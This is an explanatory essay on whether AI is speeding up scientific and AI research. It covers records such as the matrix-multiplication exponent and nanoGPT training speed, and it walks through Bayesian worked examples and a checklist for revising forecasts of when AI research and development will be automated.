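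That month OpenAI's 722 manuscripts included a proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. This was the largest single drop in the bound since 1981. At the average pace from 2010 to 2024, a drop of this size would have taken about 700 years. In November, Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) published their own account of the proof in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, so accepting the result no longer requires trusting OpenAI. Their version uses a different main tool and extends the bound from complex numbers to every number system that allows division.

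METR's verdict of "no acceleration" for ω is out of date, and its list of notes up to 16 November includes no follow-up. One jump can't establish a new rate of progress, and the bound also fell in large steps between 1978 and 1990. But nobody extrapolating from the previous 14 years would have expected this jump. Like OpenAI's other proofs, the proof behind it does not appear to have come from evolutionary program search.

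ω also illustrates why a record on a finite case may leave the general one unchanged. AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method for 4×4 matrices gives an exponent of about 2.792, while the best bound on ω was already 2.371339. To beat that, a 4×4 method would need at most 26 multiplications, because $4^{2.371339} \approx 26.8$. AlphaEvolve could have set dozens more records for small matrices without moving this series at all. A better exponent doesn't have to help with small matrices either. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's release, points out that the 9/4 proof gives no competitive method for any particular matrix size.

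### Why the flat records are a puzzle

Cunningham and Rush were surprised to find so little change in optimisation, because *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, January 2026) had set several records for about $500 per problem. It used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that is much weaker than the best closed ones. If new records are that cheap, one would expect many more of them.

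Unlike AlphaEvolve, TTT-Discover trains the language model further on the one problem it is trying to solve. In each of 50 rounds, it makes 512 attempts and adjusts the model towards the better ones, for 25,600 attempts in all.

Ordinary training of this kind would raise the average score, which is the wrong aim when a single excellent answer is enough. Yuksekgonul and colleagues instead maximise

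$$\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

where *R* is the score of an attempt and β controls how much the best attempts count. Suppose one strategy always scores 1, while another scores 5 one time in ten and otherwise 0. The safe strategy has the higher average, 1 against 0.5. With β at 2, though, the formula gives it 2 and the risky strategy 7.7, so training favours the risky one.

| Problem | Best before | TTT-Discover | New record? |
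|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380876 | Yes |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50314 | 1.50287 | Yes |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9610 | 0.9591 | No |
| Packing 26 circles in a square (higher) | 2.635983 | 2.635983 | Tied |
| TriMul kernel on an H100 chip (microseconds) | 1,371 | 1,161 | Yes |
| MLA-Decode kernel (microseconds) | 1,654 | 1,669 | No |
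| AtCoder programming contest 39 (higher) | 566,997 | 567,062 | Yes |
| Removing noise from single-cell data (higher) | 0.64 | 0.71 | Yes |

Cunningham and Rush write that the method advanced the frontier on five problems and add the paper's phrase "every problem we attempted" in brackets. This is misleading because the phrase describes which results the team reports in the paper, and the team claims new records on "almost all" of those problems. Including the failures makes the puzzle a little smaller.

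It shrinks further because none of these problems is among METR's seven series. Researchers who develop such methods tend to reuse the same few problems because that makes the methods easy to compare. Five of the seven tasks in *CURIO* (2026), an October paper on a similar method, appear in the table above. If ten systems each improve the overlap problem slightly, there will be ten announcements but no general acceleration. Drawing 25,600 independent samples from gpt-oss-120b was enough to beat AlphaEvolve's bound on that problem, with a result of 0.380906.

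### Testing the explanations

METR offers four possible reasons why AI has sped up some fields more than others: spending, difficulty, secrecy and the quality of the data.

People have spent heavily on finding vulnerabilities, and Anthropic alone is donating up to $100 million in model use for it. But the returns have been modest where someone has paid for a serious attempt at an optimisation record. In July, METR (2026) estimated from interviews with two leading contributors that people need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour, to speed up nanoGPT training by 1%. It then ran six AI agents on the problem and looked for the budget at which each agent would achieve the same gain as a person. The agent is better value only below that budget. The agents' runs cost over $10,000, yet the break-even budgets were between $0 and $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvement that held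 up when measured again, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real but small improvements. METR admits that its agents ran experiments wastefully, but doesn't think a cheaper set-up would have raised the best result much.

The larger attempt described in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Two agents spent two weeks on a version of the competition that counts training steps instead of seconds. They made about 10,000 runs, used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips and cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the chips alone would have cost $28,000 for a gain of 2%. In a later comparison by Prime Intellect, the human record was 2,600 steps and the best agent, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726. So a lack of spending doesn't explain the slow progress on nanoGPT, though it may well explain slow progress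 on the Hutter Prize or MIPLIB.

Difficulty is a better explanation. There is an enormous amount of old code that nobody has examined closely, and finding a flaw in one program doesn't make the next harder to search, whereas a new nanoGPT record has to improve on every earlier one. METR suggests that agents can find only certain types of improvement, which would explain why they do well at first and then stall, and why running the same agent twice doesn't double the gain.

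The two kernel competitions in the work of Yuksekgonul and colleagues fit this account. In the one they won, the second-best human entry took at least 1.7 times as long as the best human entry on three of the four chips, which suggests that few people had tuned their entries to the limit. In the one they failed to win, the two best human entries were within 1% of each other, a sign that little room for improvement remained. But they may have failed for another reason, since they had to develop that kernel on a different chip from the one used in the competition.

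Secrecy can explain only part of the pattern. AI laboratories have good reason to hide a faster way to train models, whereas software makers have to announce a vulnerability so that users install the fix. But the series for Stockfish, Gurobi and ω were also flat, even though Stockfish is open source, Gurobi's makers advertise every gain in speed, and mathematicians publish better bounds on ω as soon as they have them.

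The series differ in how much they can show about faster discovery. Microsoft's contains thousands of vulnerabilities, while ω had only six improvements between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, we would expect about 0.27 improvements between January and mid-August 2026. Even if AI had doubled the rate, the chance of seeing none would still have been nearly 60%. Seven months without an improvement is therefore almost no evidence about ω, though it is some evidence about nanoGPT and good evidence about Stockfish.

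The change in ω in the autumn is evidence that difficulty is the main explanation. The series moved at its old pace while people and AlphaEvolve optimised within a known framework, then dropped sharply once a model could supply a new proof. Other flat series could change just as suddenly when stronger models arrive, so their flatness in August is weak evidence of how they will move in 2027.

### What public records leave out

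Public records leave out whatever AI laboratories don't disclose. None of METR's series would have included the kernel and scheduling gains that Google reported, or similar gains that companies never announced. These data therefore can't show whether progress inside the laboratories has sped up.

The seven optimisation series also leave out most of science. They exist because improvements are easy to check, whereas physicists, chemists and biologists mostly judge one another's work on its merits rather than by a single score. Counting papers is a poor substitute, but it covers more fields. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) found in June that submissions to arXiv's category for artificial intelligence had more than quadrupled in recent years. Across the other large categories, output had grown only slightly faster than before, and this acceleration was recent and concentrated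 in a few of them. Mentions of language models in the papers had grown far more than the number of papers.

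## Deciding how far a result should move a forecast

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, to decide how far results such as AlphaEvolve's kernels, the two rejected machine-learning papers and the flat optimisation records should move a forecast. The forecaster states two rival hypotheses about when automated research will arrive and estimates how probable a result was under each. Dividing one estimate by the other gives the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. The estimates are still judgements, but anyone who disagrees with the conclusion can see which of them to dispute.

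### A worked example

The probabilities in this example are illustrative. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% probability to the event Clark forecasts, which is that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to do AI research and development with no human involvement. The rival hypothesis, that no system will be able to do this by then, gets the remaining 80%, so the prior odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

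The new evidence is that a language model with an evaluator has improved the best known answer on about a fifth of 50 open problems. The forecaster thinks a result of this kind had a 60% chance of appearing by mid-2025 if automation is coming by 2028, and a 40% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.5, and

$$0.25 \times \frac{0.6}{0.4} = 0.375, \qquad \frac{0.375}{1 + 0.375} \approx 27\%$$

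The forecast rises from 20% to 27%. The forecaster has to estimate how likely a result of this kind was under each hypothesis, because the chance of finding exactly 593 spheres in 11 dimensions was tiny under both and nobody could sensibly estimate it.

If no such result had appeared, the ratio would have been 0.4/0.6, and the forecast should have fallen to 14%. Someone who would not have lowered their forecast at all in that case has no reason to raise it now.

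The likelihood ratio also has an upper limit. No probability is above 1, so if the result had an 80% chance of appearing even without automation by 2028, the ratio is at most 1/0.8 = 1.25, and a 20% forecast can't rise above 24%. This limit matters for AlphaEvolve because FunSearch had already worked, and a successor with better language models was likely to set more records. "No automation by 2028" also includes automation in 2030, and a world where that happens would probably have looked much the same in 2025 as one where automation arrives in 2028.

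Readers can test someone else's claim by running the calculation backwards. A person whose forecast rose from 20% to 40% because of AlphaEvolve has used a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. They must therefore believe that such a result had at most a 37.5% chance of appearing if automation was not going to happen by 2028.

### Overlapping reports

Suppose the forecaster then reads about an open-source copy that matches some of AlphaEvolve's records and a newer system that slightly improves one of them. All three reports concern similar systems working on the same problems, so they are not independent. Once AlphaEvolve had worked, a copy was likely to work too, whether or not automated research was near. Using a ratio of 1.5 for each report would therefore overcount the evidence, multiplying the odds by about 3.4 and raising the forecast to 46%.

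For each later report, the forecaster should ask how probable it was under each hypothesis, given the earlier reports. If the answers are 90% and 85%, the ratio is only 1.06, and the two additional reports raise the forecast from 27% to 30%.

Forecasting methods can overlap in the same way. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, used three methods to predict when AI will automate coding. All three gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. But the same people chose the parameters for every method, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

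Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded from new evidence that AI was probably already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Agreement between the three methods had not prevented a large error, since even the most aggressive of the August forecasts had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance.

### Unpublished failures

A laboratory that tries many problems and announces only its successes will usually have something to announce. Suppose an AI system has a 3% chance of success on each problem if automated research is near and a 2% chance if it isn't. Success on one problem that the laboratory named in advance has a ratio of 1.5. If the laboratory tries 100 problems and reports only that it solved at least one, the ratio is

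$$\frac{1 - 0.97^{100}}{1 - 0.98^{100}} \approx \frac{0.95}{0.87} \approx 1.1$$

The forecast then rises from 20% to about 22%. A full list of outcomes could move it much further in either direction. Five successes in 100 would give a ratio of about 2.9, and no successes would give about 0.36.

AlphaEvolve's announcement fell between these extremes. The team reported the overall success rate but, as Davis objected, described only the problems on which AlphaEvolve set new records. The success rate is far more informative than a few examples, but readers could not judge how hard the other problems were.

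Companies also choose which facts about their own research to publish. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that companies may select information that supports a story attractive to investors. Companies can also have reasons to hide their successes. When METR studied Anthropic's research in 2026, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this by saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

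Forecasters should therefore correct mathematical records for missing failures, but they can't assume that the evidence about internal research errs in the same direction.

### Gains that the trend already contains

Google was using AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule long before Novikov and colleagues announced it, so measured trends in AI progress already include its effect. Raising a forecast based on those trends to account for AlphaEvolve makes sense only if there is reason to think its contribution will grow.

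The AI Futures Project found a similar problem in its own model, which treated the current pace of AI progress as the pace people would have achieved alone. By August 2026 the team thought AI was already speeding progress up noticeably, so the model would have counted AI's help twice, first as part of the human pace and then as a speedup on top of it. The team said this would have made automation appear to arrive too soon, and changed the code.

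### Where a search result enters a forecasting model

The AI Futures Project forecasts several milestones, starting with the automated coder, an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than give up AI. The August model estimates the date from METR's time horizon, how much AI speeds up coding at AI companies, and the leading AI company's revenue. A cap set or a faster kernel is not an input, so it matters only as evidence about one of these three.

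The team gives most weight to the coding speed-up. In the simplest version of this method, the speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially. If the speed-up is now *u*, its excess over 1 doubles every *d* months, and an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of *U*, the time remaining is

$$t = d \times \log_2 \frac{U - 1}{u - 1} \text{ months}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. With these estimates, the speed-up would reach the threshold in about 21 months, or roughly May 2028. The table changes one estimate at a time.

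| Change | Months from August 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2 |
| Present speed-up of 2.1 | 20.6 |
| Present speed-up of 1.2 | 32.8 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 14.9 |
| Threshold of 32 | 24.8 |

If tools like AlphaEvolve raised the present speed-up from 2 to 2.1, the forecast date would move by about three weeks. Even that could be double counting, since an estimate of the present speed-up should already include tools that engineers use. A shorter doubling time would matter much more, but one result isn't enough to measure it.

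The evidence on the doubling time is also weak. Anthropic's staff surveys imply that the coding speed-up rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. After correcting for an unusually strong model, the team gets a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought it was longer.

Forecasts based on time horizons leave even more room for judgement. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises an earlier version of the AI Futures model, in which a single parameter could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter describes whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, and a new bound in combinatorics provides no evidence about whether they do.

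AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains an earlier change in the project's forecasts. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because of new time-horizon data and the performance of Claude Opus 4.6. The update lists no result from evolutionary program search among the reasons.

A forecaster can still learn from such results by forecasting scored problems separately. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* does this for software engineering. Its author expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on some tasks that take people years or even decades, provided the tasks were easy to check and needed little new thinking. At 90% reliability, the expected task length was only hours or days. AlphaEvolve could reasonably move the forecast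 for easily checked tasks a long way and the forecast for open-ended research only slightly.

### The report that moved forecasts in November 2026

Evidence from inside a laboratory persuaded the AI Futures Project. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Since 80% of the additional 0.9 is about 0.7, this implies that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

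Lifland and colleagues then applied a form of Bayes' rule to their model. They kept its assumptions but discarded simulated futures in which AI's speed-up did not match METR's estimate. In the remaining futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of just 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

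The simulation is not convincing by itself, because a speed-up of 1.7 was very improbable in the original model. Few simulated futures match the evidence, so the forecast depends on the model's most extreme cases, and the model may be wrong. The team looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

The size of the surprise also depends on the analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and that including other laboratories' models lowers it to 1.4. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, its speed-up would be about 1.3. This would hardly have surprised the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

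In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi says METR's report barely changed his view because he had already expected something similar. Anthropic had previously reported a 1.7x speed-up with a recent model. Readers who had already allowed for that figure should update only on what METR added, including its independent view of the internal data.

Staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People had answered with little effort, and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

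### How far apart the forecasts are

METR's simpler model, published in February 2026, predicts that AI research will be automated several years later than the AI Futures Project now does.

| Forecast | Made in | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all mental work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
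| METR's simpler model | February 2026 | 99% of AI research and development automated | About 2032 |

METR and the AI Futures Project use different definitions and different models. Unlike METR's model, the AI Futures model treats software engineering and the choice of research directions as separate skills. The AI Futures Project also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

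METR's model is also nine months older than its report on Anthropic, so the 2032 date doesn't reflect the report's findings. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, people with an especially good record of predicting world events, underestimated it most. Experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to move cautious forecasts earlier, though we can't work out from errors over 18 months how many years to subtract from a distant date.

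### One result under two sets of assumptions

Some participants in the CSET workshop expected AI to automate research rapidly and become very advanced, while others expected slower progress that would level off. According to Toner and colleagues, even after contrary evidence, each group could use its assumptions to explain why progress would return to the course it expected.

When AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, a person expecting slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while a person expecting fast progress could blame the software connecting the models to the computer. As AI automates more tasks, people expecting fast progress think this will help automate the rest, but those expecting slow progress think the tasks automated so far are unusually easy to describe and assess.

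AlphaEvolve's faster kernel for Gemini shows how this affects a forecast. The probabilities below are again illustrative.

| | Each automated task helps to automate the next | Hard tasks will remain a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the result with automation by 2028 | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of the result without it | 40% | 75% |
| Likelihood ratio | 2 | 1.07 |
| New forecast, starting from 20% | 33% | 21% |

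Both forecasters think the result was likely if automation is near. They disagree about how likely it was if automation is not near, and they can't resolve this by examining the kernel itself. The forecaster who expects a bottleneck thinks AI would automate tasks like optimizing a kernel long before the rest of research.

In practice they would also start from different forecasts. If they began at 50% and 5%, the result would move them to 67% and 5.3%, and they would disagree more than before, even though neither had miscalculated. Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may therefore not be enough to settle the dispute, and that an intelligence explosion could be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

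The same difficulty applies to METR's November report. Much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so a forecaster who expects a bottleneck can accept that Anthropic is improving faster on those tasks without expecting the same in the rest of research.

Evidence about harder tasks would help. Toner and colleagues rank AI research tasks in rough order of difficulty: engineering, running experiments, proposing ideas and choosing a research strategy. AlphaEvolve's kernels count as engineering. At the time, the workshop's organisers knew of no benchmarks for the two hardest levels, and they warn that clear evidence of progress there might appear only shortly before full automation. They suggest watching how quickly AI moves from one level to the next. Some evidence on proposing ideas has since appeared. In August 2026, AI Futures Project cited preliminary results that put Claude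 Opus 5 level with human experts in choosing promising research directions, though only on tasks with checkable answers.

### Which observations deserve more weight

*Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, a LessWrong post from January 2026, ranks possible observations in advance. Its hypothesis, a software-only takeoff, is narrower than automated research by 2028. It means that AI improves AI software faster and faster until it reaches superintelligence, without needing more chips. Such a takeoff depends largely on whether returns to research are above 1.

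| Weight | Observation |
|---|---|
| Strong | AI progress keeps accelerating after the supply of chips nears its limit |
| Strong | A good randomised trial shows that additional research labour produces compounding gains |
| Strong | Groups with few chips keep making large contributions to algorithms |
| Strong | Ideas from small experiments also work at large scale |
| Medium | Laboratories keep making up for a shortage of chips with talent |
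| Weaker | AI greatly speeds up coding |
| Weak | Conceptual or mathematical work proves especially useful for machine learning |

A new cap set isn't even weak evidence on this list, unless it helps with machine learning. A faster kernel is closest to the entry on coding, which the writer gives less weight because the ability to choose good research directions is likely to be the main limit once AI has automated everything else.

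METR's report comes closer to the strong evidence at the top, because Anthropic's progress accelerated without faster growth in training compute. But the writer is also concerned about the compute used for experiments, since an increase in it could be mistaken for a return on AI labour. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, another post, recommends targeted experiments for a similar reason: existing data leave the returns too uncertain.

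One commenter doubted that evidence from before a takeoff can reveal much. AI might scale up some mental ability that people can't, such as learning from very few experiments, which would make past human research a poor guide. The writer replied that early AI researchers would probably resemble a large human workforce, so low returns today would make a takeoff less likely to start. The commenter answered that even if one generation of AI fails to start a takeoff, the next might succeed. If so, a lack of acceleration should lower the forecast only gradually.

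### A checklist for the next result

1. Write down the milestone, the date and your current probability before reading the details.
2. Estimate how likely a result of this kind was even if automated research is far off. If the answer is 80%, the ratio can't be above 1.25.
3. Decide how much you would have lowered your forecast if the result had not appeared.
4. If you have already updated on a similar system or the same problems, count only what is new.
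5. Find out how many problems the team tried, and whether it named them in advance.
6. Check when people began using the system, in case the trend you are extrapolating already includes it.
7. Name the input to your forecast that the result changes. If there isn't one, leave the date alone.
8. Repeat the calculation with the assumptions of someone who disagrees with you. If the two answers are far apart, report both.
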